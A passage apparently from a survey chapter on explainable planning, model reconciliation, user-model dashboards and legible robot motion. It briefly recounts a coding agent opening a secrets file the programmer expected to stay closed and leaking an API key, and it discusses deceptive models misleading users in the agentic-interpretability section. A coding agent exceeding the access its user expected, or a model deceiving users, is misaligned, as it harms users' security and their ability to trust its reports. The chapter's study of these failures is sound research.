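Sometimes the person has a specific alternative in mind. If they ask why the robot didn't take the corridor on the left, the explanation only has to show that this route is no better than the robot's, which may take fewer corrections than ruling out every possible route. But the person may then suggest another route, and the exchange can become long.

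The same approach can explain why no plan exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies it to systems that combine separate decisions with continuous change, such as water-level monitoring. In this case, the person wrongly believes that an impossible task can be done, and the system corrects their beliefs about whatever makes it impossible.

### How people explain a plan

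The theory assumes that a good explanation leaves out irrelevant differences. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues examined whether people explain plans this way in a 2019 paper also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Its two studies are based on the search-and-rescue mission described earlier. Rubble has blocked some routes through a damaged building and collapsed walls have opened others, so the human commander's map is out of date.

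In the first study, 22 people played the robot. Each saw 12 planned routes, with the true map next to the commander's map. They had to mark changes on the commander's map that would show that the route worked and that no other was better. The researchers told only ten of them to use as little information as possible.

People who were not told to be brief mostly marked every difference between the maps, which is a model patch explanation. Those who were told to be brief mostly produced minimally complete explanations. The researchers had expected both groups to leave out irrelevant details. They suggest that the full list was acceptable because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time. A commander in a real emergency would have less patience for a full list.

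Because the researchers asked for changes to a map, the study can't show that people would naturally explain a plan by correcting someone's model. Participants generally agreed that the map changes were necessary but were less sure they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the cost of the planned route with that of an alternative. Others left out corrections that the commander could work out by watching. For example, if the robot has already driven through a corridor that the commander thought was blocked, nobody needs to say that the corridor is clear.

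### When people ask for an explanation

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged the robot's routes on the same 12 maps. They saw only the commander's map, which they knew might be wrong, and had to decide whether each route was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass.

Participants earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost five points for an explanation and none for passing. The researchers also warned them of a 400-point penalty for approving a route that the robot couldn't follow, although there were no such routes. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $10 on top of their $10 fee.

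Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, but the study doesn't show how much the explanations improved accuracy, because the researchers analysed only the judgements of people who had asked. Every route that came with a minimally complete or model patch explanation was also optimal, so a participant could have judged all of those routes correctly by simply trusting the robot.

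The results for plan patch explanations are more informative. On some maps, the plan patch showed that the route would work but not that it was optimal. Participants mostly recognised this and called the route workable, which the researchers counted as correct. People who simply trusted the robot would have called the route optimal.

The study also tested when people ask for an explanation. According to the theory, they should ask only when they can see a better route on their own map. But in about 40% of cases where the robot's route was not optimal on their map, participants did not ask. They still asked in about a third of cases where it was optimal.

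The scoring explains some of the unnecessary requests. Suppose an explanation would settle the matter. Asking for one and then answering correctly earns 45 points. Someone who answers without asking, and has a probability $p$ of being right, can expect

$$50p - 20(1-p) = 70p - 20$$

This is more than 45 only if $p$ is above about 93%. The 400-point penalty favoured caution even more, since giving up five points was worthwhile if people thought there was little more than a 1% chance that the robot couldn't follow the route. Chakraborti and colleagues likewise attribute the extra requests partly to the scoring, which they designed to imitate the high stakes of a rescue. They also point out that checking a route is hard work for people, who may not be sure that the best route on their map is the best.

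The same scoring gave participants a strong reason to ask whenever they were in doubt, which makes the missing requests harder to explain. Participants may not have noticed the better route, or they may have seen it and assumed the robot knew about rubble that wasn't on their map. The researchers looked for signs that people asked less as they came to trust the robot, but found no clear trend. They think the limits of human reasoning are the most likely cause, and accept that their theory doesn't yet account for those limits.

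An earlier version of the paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), adds that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one that asked often and one that asked rarely. It also reports that the robot's route was already optimal on the participant's map in only 40 cases, so the "third" amounts to about 13 requests. Even these counts should be treated with caution, because the same version lists 382 cases that required an explanation, but 27 people judging 12 maps each would produce only 324 cases.

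If people often fail to ask about plans that look wrong on their own map, a system can't assume that silence means they understand. The participants could at least see the robot's whole route, while the programmer saw only a working weather program.

### People who do not plan perfectly

Both kinds of unexpected behaviour give reason to doubt the assumption that people plan as well as the system does. Step 2 of the search finds the optimal plan in the person's model and treats it as the plan the person expects. But people may overlook that plan, or find it without being sure it is optimal.

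In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues accept that people aren't perfectly rational but argue that the method has still produced useful explanations in studies. The second search-and-rescue study partly supports this, since people who read an explanation usually drew the right conclusion from it, but the study doesn't help predict who needs an explanation.

Another reply is to relax the definition. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that a plan could count as explained if its cost in the person's updated model is close enough to the optimum:

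$$C(\pi, M_h^R + \mathcal{E}) - C^*_{M_h^R + \mathcal{E}} < \delta$$

If $\delta$ were 2 in the Fetch example, the robot's four-step plan would need no explanation, because it is only one step longer than the plan the person expects. This could account for some of the missing requests, since people may not notice or care about a small detour. It can't account for the unnecessary requests, because people also asked about routes that were optimal on their own map, and such routes pass this test for any value of $\delta$. The 2021 paper also suggests comparing the robot's plan with several of the best plans in the person's model, but this doesn't explain why someone would question the best plan either.

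People who ask about an optimal route may need help with reasoning. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) separates this problem from model reconciliation and calls its solution "inference reconciliation". A commander with a perfect map may still be unable to compare hundreds of routes, and correcting the map would not help.

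In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe three ways a system can help. It can let people ask about particular alternatives, simplify the problem by leaving out details or dividing it into smaller goals, or give an example. A commander who asks why the robot avoided the stairs could see the best route that uses them and how much worse it is than the robot's route. However, these methods come mostly from techniques for reducing a computer's workload, and Sreedharan and colleagues concede that researchers are far from being able to model how much effort a person needs to understand an explanation.

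### When the system is wrong about the person

For this search, Chakraborti and colleagues also assumed that the system knows the person's model. This let them study explanation separately from the problem of finding out what people believe. The system has only an estimate of the person's model, written $\tilde{M}_h^R$ in the earlier notation, and it searches through versions of that estimate.

In the Fetch example, a small error in the system's estimate of what the person knows can make an explanation fail. Suppose the system assumes that the person lacks all three facts, but the person already knows that moving requires a crouch. The system finds that one correction is enough and tells them that moving requires a tucked arm. The robot's plan still looks unworkable to them, because it seems to leave out the crouch.

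A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this problem. It remains complete whatever else the person learns, so it also works if they already know more than the system assumed. But it can still fail if the person holds a false belief that the system has not considered, such as the idea that Fetch can push the block. The system must discover that belief before it can correct it.

Search and rescue suits the assumption because both parties start with the same floor plan. In the second study, the researchers supplied the commander's map themselves. Yet Sreedharan and colleagues left out the people who didn't ask for explanations, reasoning that these people may have been using a different model from the one on the screen. If so, the assumption can fail even in an experiment designed to satisfy it. It is harder to defend in other settings. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation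 through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, call it unrealistic for robots that help people at home, since nobody wants to describe their entire mental model to a machine. Their system uses a language model to infer the relevant mismatch from the person's question.

### When the system is wrong about the world

Model reconciliation changes the person's model to match the robot's, but the robot's model may be the wrong one. In that case, its explanation can meet all four requirements and still persuade someone of something false. The employment counsellors faced a related problem when they learned how a tool treated university degrees but had no reason to think the tool was right.

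Besch and colleagues let users respond to a robot's explanation by correcting its model. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why it won't open a drawer, it may explain that its model lists the drawer as already open. The user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system then changes its model.

The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, three times each. In 79% of runs, it correctly explained why an action was blocked. Many of the errors came from the robot's unusual names for objects. For example, its database listed a kitchen cabinet under the product name "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an Ikea bag. Accuracy rose to 92% when the researchers added a dictionary of such names. A correction that is accurate in the robot's own terms can still mislead the person if the system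 translates it badly.

These tests measured whether the explanations were correct, not whether they helped anyone, and the researchers operated the robot themselves. The user can also be mistaken. When a user insists that an object is present, the system first looks for it in the camera image, but it can eventually add the object without finding a match. When a user insists that a microwave door is open, the system changes its model without checking.

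## What if the system does not know what the person believes?

The search for a minimal explanation starts from the person's model of the system, which the system can usually only estimate. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe several ways to explain a plan when this estimate has gaps or doesn't exist.

### One explanation for every possible belief

Suppose a robot knows most of what a person believes about it but is unsure whether the person holds $k$ other beliefs. There are then $2^k$ possible versions of $M_h^R$. In the book's search-and-rescue example, the robot is unsure about four beliefs, including whether the commander thinks it can use its hands, so there are sixteen versions.

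A *conformant explanation* is a single set of corrections that works for every version of what the person might believe. Fetch's four-step plan puzzled someone who didn't know that moving requires a tucked arm or that tucking the arm includes a crouch. This time, the robot can't tell whether the person knows that moving requires a crouch. The table shows how the plan would look to the person after each explanation.

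| What the robot explains | Person doesn't know that moving requires a crouch | Person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Optimal | Would not work |
| Tucking includes a crouch | One step too long | Optimal |
| Both facts | Optimal | Optimal |

Only the explanation with both facts works either way. If the robot puts the chance that the person doesn't know about the crouch at 80%, then the first fact alone has an 80% chance of working. Sreedharan and colleagues call this probability the robustness of an explanation:

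$$R(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ is optimal in } M_i + \mathcal{E}} P(M_i)$$

Here the $M_i$ are the possible versions of the person's model, and $P(M_i)$ is the probability that the person holds version $i$. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1.

Thirty uncertain beliefs would give more than a billion versions, but the system needs to test only the easiest and the hardest. In the easiest version, every uncertain belief is set to make the task easier, with few requirements and many helpful effects. In the hardest, they are all set the other way. A plan that is optimal in the easiest version and still works in the hardest is optimal in all of them, because no version allows a better plan than the easiest one does.

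A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know, which can annoy them and reduce their trust. The robot can avoid this by asking a question first, which makes the explanation *conditional*. If the person knows about the crouch, the robot only has to add that tucking includes one; otherwise, it only has to say that moving requires a tucked arm.

The wording of the question matters because it can reveal the fact being asked about. After being asked "Did you know it has to crouch before it moves?", someone who then hears only about the tucked arm will think the plan can't work. Asking "What does it have to do before it moves?" avoids this problem. Sreedharan and colleagues also raise an ethical concern. By choosing its questions to keep the explanation short, the robot exploits gaps in the person's knowledge, which one could regard as lying by omission.

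### Learning what people accept

A system with no estimate of the person's beliefs could learn from other people. Researchers would show volunteers the steps of a plan along with various facts about the robot, and ask whether each step made sense. A model trained on their answers would then predict whether a new user would accept a step after hearing a given set of facts. The system looks for the cheapest set that should make the whole plan acceptable:

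$$\underset{m \subseteq \mu}{\arg\min}\; C(m) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\pi, m) = 1$$

Here $\mu$ is the set of facts the system could communicate, $C(m)$ is the cost of communicating the set $m$, and $f(\pi, m)$ is 1 if the model predicts that the user will accept every step of the plan $\pi$.

This works only if new users resemble the volunteers. It also predicts whether people will accept a step, and they may accept it for bad reasons. If the volunteers were programmers who had watched a coding agent write a working weather program, most would probably accept every step, and the system would learn not to mention the leaked key.

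The system can also assume that the person has a simplified version of the robot's model, with some facts missing. When they suggest an alternative plan, the system tells them only the facts needed to show why that plan fails. This suits people who know too little, but not the programmer, who believed in a barrier that didn't exist.

### When the system has no words for its reasons

These methods also assume that the system and the person describe the task in the same terms. A system that learned its task from raw data may represent it in a form a user can't understand. The book's example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game in which a character collects treasure while avoiding traps and enemies.

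An AI player has to get its character to a key. Its plan is to climb down to the lowest platform, jump over a skull, climb a ladder and take the key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why the character can't just walk left past the skull or attack it, an action the researchers added to the game for this example. The AI player can run both alternatives in a simulator to find that the first fails and the second has a higher total cost. But it works from screen images or the contents of the game's memory, neither of which is labelled with concepts such as "skull".

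The user therefore lists concepts that seem relevant and picks example screens where each is true or false. The system trains a classifier on the examples to recognise each concept in new situations.

To explain why walking left failed, the system lists every concept that was false at that moment, since the missing requirement should be among them. It then samples situations where walking left works and crosses out any concept that is false in at least one of them. For example, the list might begin with "no skull on the left", "holding the key", "on a ladder" and "on the top platform".

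| Situation in which walking left works | Concepts crossed out | Concepts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| On the top platform, without the key | Holding the key; on a ladder | No skull on the left; on the top platform |
| On the lowest platform, past the skull | On the top platform | No skull on the left |

The system can now explain that the character can walk left only when there is no skull on the left. To estimate the cost of attacking, it samples situations with a skull on the left and records the lowest cost it finds. It can then report that attacking there costs at least 500, while its entire plan costs 20.

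With too few samples, the system can fail to eliminate a wrong concept. If it had tested only the top platform, it couldn't have ruled out "on the top platform" as a requirement. The classifiers also make mistakes, so one apparent counterexample may not be enough to eliminate a concept. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore calculate how confident the system should be in each explanation.

If every concept is crossed out, the user's list is missing the one that explains why the move failed. The system can show the screen where the move failed beside screens where it worked and ask the user what is different. This helps if the user knows the concept but forgot to list it. Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no general method for teaching people a concept they don't have.

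### Either party may be missing something

In a conversation, people can reveal what they believe and also tell the system what it has missed. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a method for cases in which the robot, the person or both lack relevant facts. Each has a plan and a prediction of the other's plan. The method looks for explanations that minimise

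$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) + d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H)$$

where $\pi^R$ is the robot's plan, $\pi^{H(R)}$ is the plan the person expects from the robot, $\pi^H$ and $\pi^{R(H)}$ are the same with the roles reversed, and $d$ measures the difference between two plans. Reconciliation is complete when both differences are small enough.

A conversation starts when the person interrupts or when the robot sees them do something it didn't expect. Suppose that while they prepare a dinner party, the robot expects the person to roast a chicken but sees them chopping vegetables. The robot describes the difference and asks about it. If the person says that a guest is vegetarian, a language model identifies this as a fact the robot lacks, and the robot updates its planning model. If instead the person lacks a fact, the robot tells them and asks them to repeat it in their own words.

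Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment based on such a dinner party, but their paper reports no results. They plan to compare cases in which the robot, the person, both or neither lack information, and to count how many facts differ between each party's knowledge and the full list. Everything the two believe at the start is true, so they only have to pool their knowledge. The experiment would therefore not show whether the method can correct a false belief like the programmer's.

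The person and the system can also agree and both be wrong. If neither knows that a guest has a nut allergy, they may predict each other's actions perfectly while cooking something dangerous, and the method would treat their models as reconciled.

Even so, letting the system start the conversation could help with a problem like the leak. A coding agent that expected users to keep live keys out of project folders could treat the programmer's key as a surprise and ask about it before opening the file.

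### Reading a belief from a question

The wheelchair-mounted robot arm described earlier relies on the user to speak first. A question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" suggests that the user thinks there is such a cup and that the robot can see it. Besch and colleagues use a language model to extract the action and the object from the question. The system then runs a series of checks and stops when it finds an explanation.

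| Check | The user asks why the robot can't... | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does it know this kind of object? | grasp the pineapple | It doesn't know what a pineapple is |
| Can it already do this? | grasp the apple | It can, so there is no mismatch |
| Has it located the object? | grasp the purple mug | It hasn't seen a purple mug |
| Is some condition unmet? | pour into the mug | It isn't holding the thermos |
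| If none of these applies | cut the apple | It hasn't learned to cut |

When the problem was an object that the robot hadn't located, the explanation was right in all 39 test runs. A language model that saw only the camera image and a general description of the robot did considerably worse, so access to the robot's own records was essential. The relatively small model sometimes misinterpreted adjectives. In an early test, it wrongly inferred that the robot had located a "greenish mug" because a green apple was in view.

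The system doesn't need a full account of the user's beliefs, because the user's question shows which belief is causing trouble. But the system can't help someone who, like the programmer, sees nothing to ask about.

### Agentic interpretability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, argue that language models should take the initiative in helping people understand them. Their proposal, which they call agentic interpretability, has three components:

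- **Proactive assistance:** the language model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for a question.
- **Multi-turn interaction:** the user's understanding develops over a conversation, with room to go back and clarify.
- **A mutual mental model:** the language model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to choose what to explain. The user in turn builds a better mental model of the language model.

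When the conversation is about the language model itself, the model's record of the user's understanding is a form of $\tilde{M}_h^R$. This record may be just the earlier conversation or an organised map of what the user has understood. Kim and colleagues argue that without one, the language model has to guess what the user needs or explain far too much.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a way to teach people concepts they don't have. In a method called neologism learning, researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary for a concept that human language doesn't quite capture, and people can then discuss the concept with the model. In an earlier study, researchers taught chess grandmasters concepts drawn from AlphaZero, a game-playing AI. Kim and colleagues imagine a conversational version that would discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play,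 and set puzzles to suit. Their examples of agentic interpretability are hypothetical, and they report no experiment.

Kim and colleagues respond to several objections, including that a language model may not cooperate and that a deceptive one could mislead the user. They reply that most advanced models in mid-2025 didn't show severe, overt deception, so people should learn from these models while they can. Where deception is a serious risk, they recommend methods that inspect a model's internal workings directly. They also suggest questioning a model while altering those workings, because a deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what researchers can see inside it. This reply narrows the proposal considerably, since a user can't tell from a friendly conversation alone whether a model is being honest.

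A conversation may also miss important behaviour, because it covers only what comes up. Kim and colleagues accept this and consider their approach less suitable for high-stakes safety work, which needs more complete methods. In everyday use, an incomplete explanation can be good enough if it includes the fact that matters to the user. How well the language model chooses that fact depends on how well it understands the user.

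Finally, a conversation leaves no standard record for other people to inspect, unlike an image with the influential pixels highlighted. Kim and colleagues suggest that the language model could write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, for people to check and improve. Others could then see what explanation the user received, but they would still need separate evidence that it was true.

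### Showing people the system's picture of them

Language models are often unreliable when they describe how they reached an answer. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines a language model's internal representation of the user, which is part of $M_r^H$.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from these numbers:

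$$p = \sigma(\langle X, \theta \rangle)$$

Here $X$ is a list of 5,120 activations, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The study used Llama 2 Chat, an open model that is now old. To produce training data, language models role-played 13,900 conversations in which the user had a known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified these attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy.

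The researchers also changed the model's picture of the user by pushing its activations in a direction learned by a second set of probes. They tried this on 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 matched the answers to the type of user they had set in 93% to 100% of cases. In one test, the chatbot at first suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

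Their dashboard, TalkTuner, shows the four attributes beside the chat, with a confidence level for each. Users can change an attribute and have the chatbot answer again. Nineteen people tried it while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the dashboard showed their age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

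Many participants used the controls to see how the chatbot would treat someone else, and nearly half found biased answers. One who asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary got eight days after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three found that the chatbot gave more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Such discoveries often reduced trust, while an accurate picture of the user increased it. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy. One said that if the picture existed anyway, she would rather see it and be able to change it.

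A man who asked for outfit ideas kept getting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. The classification was wrong, but it explained the chatbot's behaviour. An explanation of the interaction needs to include the system's model of the user, even when that model is false.

The participants were mostly students and researchers, and the study did not test whether they could predict the chatbot's behaviour better afterwards. The probes' high accuracy also can't establish whether Llama 2 had an internal representation of its user, because the role-played users' wording revealed their characteristics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only fragments of words from the same conversations, with no language model, was 91% to 98% accurate. The steering tests are better evidence because they changed the chatbot's answers, but they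 don't prove that the chatbot relies on the same activations when nobody interferes.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) extends this work to 13 attributes and three newer open models. It compresses each model's representation of the user into a "user vector". Probes can read the attributes from this vector almost as accurately as from the full activations.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) instead showed people a chart that predicted a chatbot's traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, from its activations. Participants wrote the instructions for the chatbot, which was meant to give emotional support. Their expectations differed from the activations on 11 of the 15 traits analysed. The chart made them trust the chatbot more but didn't change how they revised their instructions. More trust isn't necessarily an improvement for people whose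 expectations were wrong.

Few such tools exist for ordinary users. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven interfaces for exploring the inside of AI models. Only three of them, TalkTuner and two versions of Neural Transparency, are for people without technical training. Huang and colleagues also imagine a more ambitious tool called Latent Mirror. A user who wondered why an assistant kept suggesting low-salt recipes could learn that it had inferred a chronic illness from a symptom the user mentioned once, and could then suppress that inference. They warn that companies could use the same information for targeted advertising, and that methods for putting activations into words may produce descriptions the model's computation doesn't support.

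To prevent the leak, a display would have to show something else, the agent's estimate of what the programmer believes about it ($\tilde{M}_h^R$).

### Correcting what people read into an explanation

More information can also create false beliefs, including beliefs about the explanation itself. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact about them changed and the rest stayed the same. All nine used the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the current score. But a steep curve shows only that changing a fact would change the score a lot, not how much the fact's current value contributed to it.

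Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because reading them correctly depends on details they hide. Participants rarely noticed when an explanation couldn't answer their question, and they filled the gap with their own assumptions. Seeing three kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably help, and some people thought one explanation confirmed their misreading of another. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question often didn't correct the original mistake either.

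Explanation Navigator treats a question as evidence of what the person thinks the current explanation can show. It works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer this, using a prepared description of what each kind of explanation shows and leaves out.
3. If the explanation can't answer, it says why.
4. It then provides an explanation that can.

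The researchers tested it on 316 people in six conditions. Participants saw either the curves or a feature importance chart, which shows how much each fact raised or lowered the applicant's score. For each type of explanation, one group saw only the explanation and a brief note, another used a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third used the full system. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised this.

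| | Explanation only | Chatbot explains the limits | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Users of the full system also did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer. With the feature importance chart, their accuracy on these rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. This suggests that they had not simply become more cautious, because answering "cannot tell" more often out of caution would have lowered their accuracy on these questions. The paper's overall scores for this chart are about five points higher than these separate results imply, but the improvement is nearly the same either way.

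Practice may account for part of the gain, since people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study. It is less likely to explain the advantage of the full system over the limited chatbot, because those groups spent almost the same amount of time. No group received a second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first, so the evidence that both steps are necessary comes from the nine interviews rather than the experiment.

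Participants didn't find the explanations significantly easier to understand with the full system, even though they understood them much better.

Explanation Navigator depends on someone writing down in advance what each explanation can show and how people tend to misread it. This is manageable for a few standard charts but much harder for everything a coding agent might do. Developers could start with known mistakes, such as the belief that .gitignore stops an agent from reading a file.

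## When should a system act as expected instead of explaining itself?

A system can choose a plan that the person already expects, instead of keeping its own plan and changing what the person believes, as in model reconciliation. The coding agent could have written the line that loads the key without opening secrets.json, which the programmer expected to stay closed. The key would then have stayed on the programmer's machine.

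Planning researchers call a system's behaviour explicable when it is close to what a person's model of the system, $M_h^R$, leads them to expect. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish this from legible behaviour, which helps someone work out the system's goal early, and from predictable behaviour, which lets someone who already knows the goal foresee the remaining steps.

### One robot crossing a lobby

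In an invented example, a hospital robot crosses a lobby divided into squares. The pharmacy is two squares to the left and three ahead, and the laboratory is two squares to the right and three ahead. The robot is going to the pharmacy and moves one square at a time. The shortest routes take five moves, two left and three forward in any order, so there are ten of them.

All ten routes are explicable to a nurse who knows where the robot is going, because none of them wastes a move. Suppose the robot makes both left moves first. A visitor who knows only that it is heading for one of the two doors can guess after one move that it is going to the pharmacy, so the route is legible. After two moves, the only shortest way to the pharmacy is straight ahead, so the nurse can predict the rest.

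If the robot goes forward three squares first, the nurse can then predict that it will move left twice, but the visitor still can't tell which door it is heading for. This route is just as explicable and eventually predictable, but legible only near the end. Behaviour can also be predictable without being explicable. If the robot turned down a long corridor with no side doors, the nurse would know where it had to go next but not why it had gone in.

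Researchers who study robot motion use "predictable" differently from planning researchers. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call motion predictable if it matches what an observer would expect given the goal, which is closer to what planning researchers call explicable.

### Scoring a route

The explicability score measures how far a plan $\pi$ is from the nearest plan the person expects. In its simplest form it is

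$$E(\pi, M_h^R) = -\min_{\pi' \in \Pi_h} D(\pi, \pi')$$

where $\Pi_h$ is the set of expected plans, usually the optimal ones in $M_h^R$, and $D$ is a measure of distance. A score of zero means that the plan is exactly as expected.

The choice of $D$ determines which differences between plans count. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a self-driving car that turns left, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. One of their measures, the share of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, would give this car a distance of zero from a car that signals first, because both perform the same actions. Comparing the situation after each step would reveal the difference. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest combining several distances and fitting the combination to people's ratings of plans. If the system doesn't have $M_h^R$, it can learn from people who label each action with the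 subgoal it serves, and treat any action without a label as unexpected.

For legibility, Dragan and Srinivasa model an observer who uses Bayes' rule to work out the goal. The observer assumes that the robot prefers cheap paths, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. The probability of a goal $G$ is then

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\,\frac{\exp(-C_{\text{so far}} - C^*_{\text{rest}}(G))}{\exp(-C^*_{\text{start}}(G))}$$

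Here $P(G)$ is the observer's initial belief, $C_{\text{so far}}$ is the cost of the path already taken, $C^*_{\text{rest}}(G)$ is the cost of the best way to finish, and $C^*_{\text{start}}(G)$ is the cost of the best path from the start. The fraction falls as the robot wastes more effort on its way to $G$.

After one move left, the hospital robot can still reach the pharmacy in five moves total, but reaching the laboratory would now take seven instead of five. The fraction is 1 for the pharmacy and $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, for the laboratory. A visitor who was 50% sure that the robot was going to the pharmacy should now be 88% sure.

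| Moves made | Left first: visitor's confidence in the pharmacy | Left first: shortest routes still open | Forward first: visitor's confidence in the pharmacy | Forward first: shortest routes still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 1 | 88% | 4 | 50% | 6 |
| 2 | 98% | 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 3 | 98% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 88% | 1 |

A route's legibility score is the observer's average confidence in the true goal, weighted toward the early moves. If the weights fall from 5 for the first move to 1 for the last, going left first scores 0.95 and going forward first scores 0.58. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses this kind of score.

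In the lobby, the robot can reveal its goal without taking a longer route. A robot arm reaching for one of two neighbouring objects often can't. A straight reach is most efficient but ambiguous, while curving away from the other object reveals the target sooner but takes longer. Experiments in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) confirmed that matching expectations and revealing the goal can conflict. They don't always conflict, though. In a corridor, the efficient path to one end can already rule out the other (*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 2026).

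A robot can also exaggerate too much. In studies with novice users, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer up to a point, but then people became confused and less confident. The formula can't represent this confusion because it divides all the observer's belief among the listed goals. A visitor who sees the robot swing far past the pharmacy may decide that it is broken. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for this in a more general model, where the observer can also conclude that none of their ideas about the robot fits its behavior.

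More recent systems learn expressive motion from data. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system of this kind for ignoring how ambiguous its surroundings are. This is a weakness because a robot reaching for the only cup on a table has no reason to exaggerate its motion.

Motion can also show a person what the robot has inferred about them. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot infers the goal of the user it is helping and favours movements that are much more likely under that goal than under any other. This makes part of the system's model of the person, $M_r^H$, visible without a screen, and a user who sees the arm heading for the wrong cup has a chance to correct it.

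There is some evidence that people benefit when a robot's motion is predictable and legible. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that such motion improved performance on a shared physical task, as well as people's trust and comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites similar findings but notes that researchers have hardly explored how legible motion affects the corrections people give a robot.

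### The price of a correction

Acting as expected can force a system to take a worse plan, while explaining a better one takes time and attention. Sreedharan and colleagues combine these costs and look for the plan $\pi$ and set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest total:

$$\alpha\, C(\pi) + \beta\, C(\mathcal{E}) + \lambda\, C_{IE}(\pi, M_h^R + \mathcal{E})$$

The terms are the cost of the plan, the cost of explaining it, and a penalty for whatever still looks odd after the explanation. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much each term matters.

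In an invented example with all weights equal to 1, a rescue robot can take a short route that costs 10. The commander's map wrongly shows this route blocked in two places, so the commander expects the robot to take another route, which costs 16. Taking the short route without explanation carries a penalty of 7.

| Robot's choice | Total at 2 per correction | Total at 4 per correction |
|---|---|---|
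| Short route with both corrections | **14** | 18 |
| Expected route | 16 | **16** |
| Short route with no explanation | 17 | 17 |

Explaining is best when each correction has a low weight, and acting as expected is best when each has a weight above 3. Giving only one correction wouldn't help, because the map would still show the short route blocked. The result also depends on the penalty for leaving the commander puzzled, which someone has to choose because the formula can't supply it. If that penalty were below 4, the robot would do best to take the short route without explanation at either correction weight.

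Sometimes the system can't do what the person expects. In a demonstration in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2018), a commander expects a robot to take a route that has become impassable. The robot can take its own best route and give three corrections to the commander's map, or clear rubble from another passage and give only one. Its planner searches through corrected versions of the map, and a setting determines how much extra effort the robot will make to avoid giving a correction.

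This search can be slow, like the search for a minimal explanation. But the planner has to run it only once per problem, and can then compare the same results under different settings.

The paper also reports results from the rescue experiment described earlier, in which each participant saw the robot's best plan on half of the 12 maps. On the others, they could instead see the plan they would expect from their own map, or a "balanced" plan that gave up some efficiency to shorten the explanation.

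| Robot's plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected plan | 0 | 16 |

On these averages, the robot's best plan has the lowest total cost if a correction costs less than 2, the balanced plan if it costs between 2 and 7.5, and the expected plan if it costs more than 7.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

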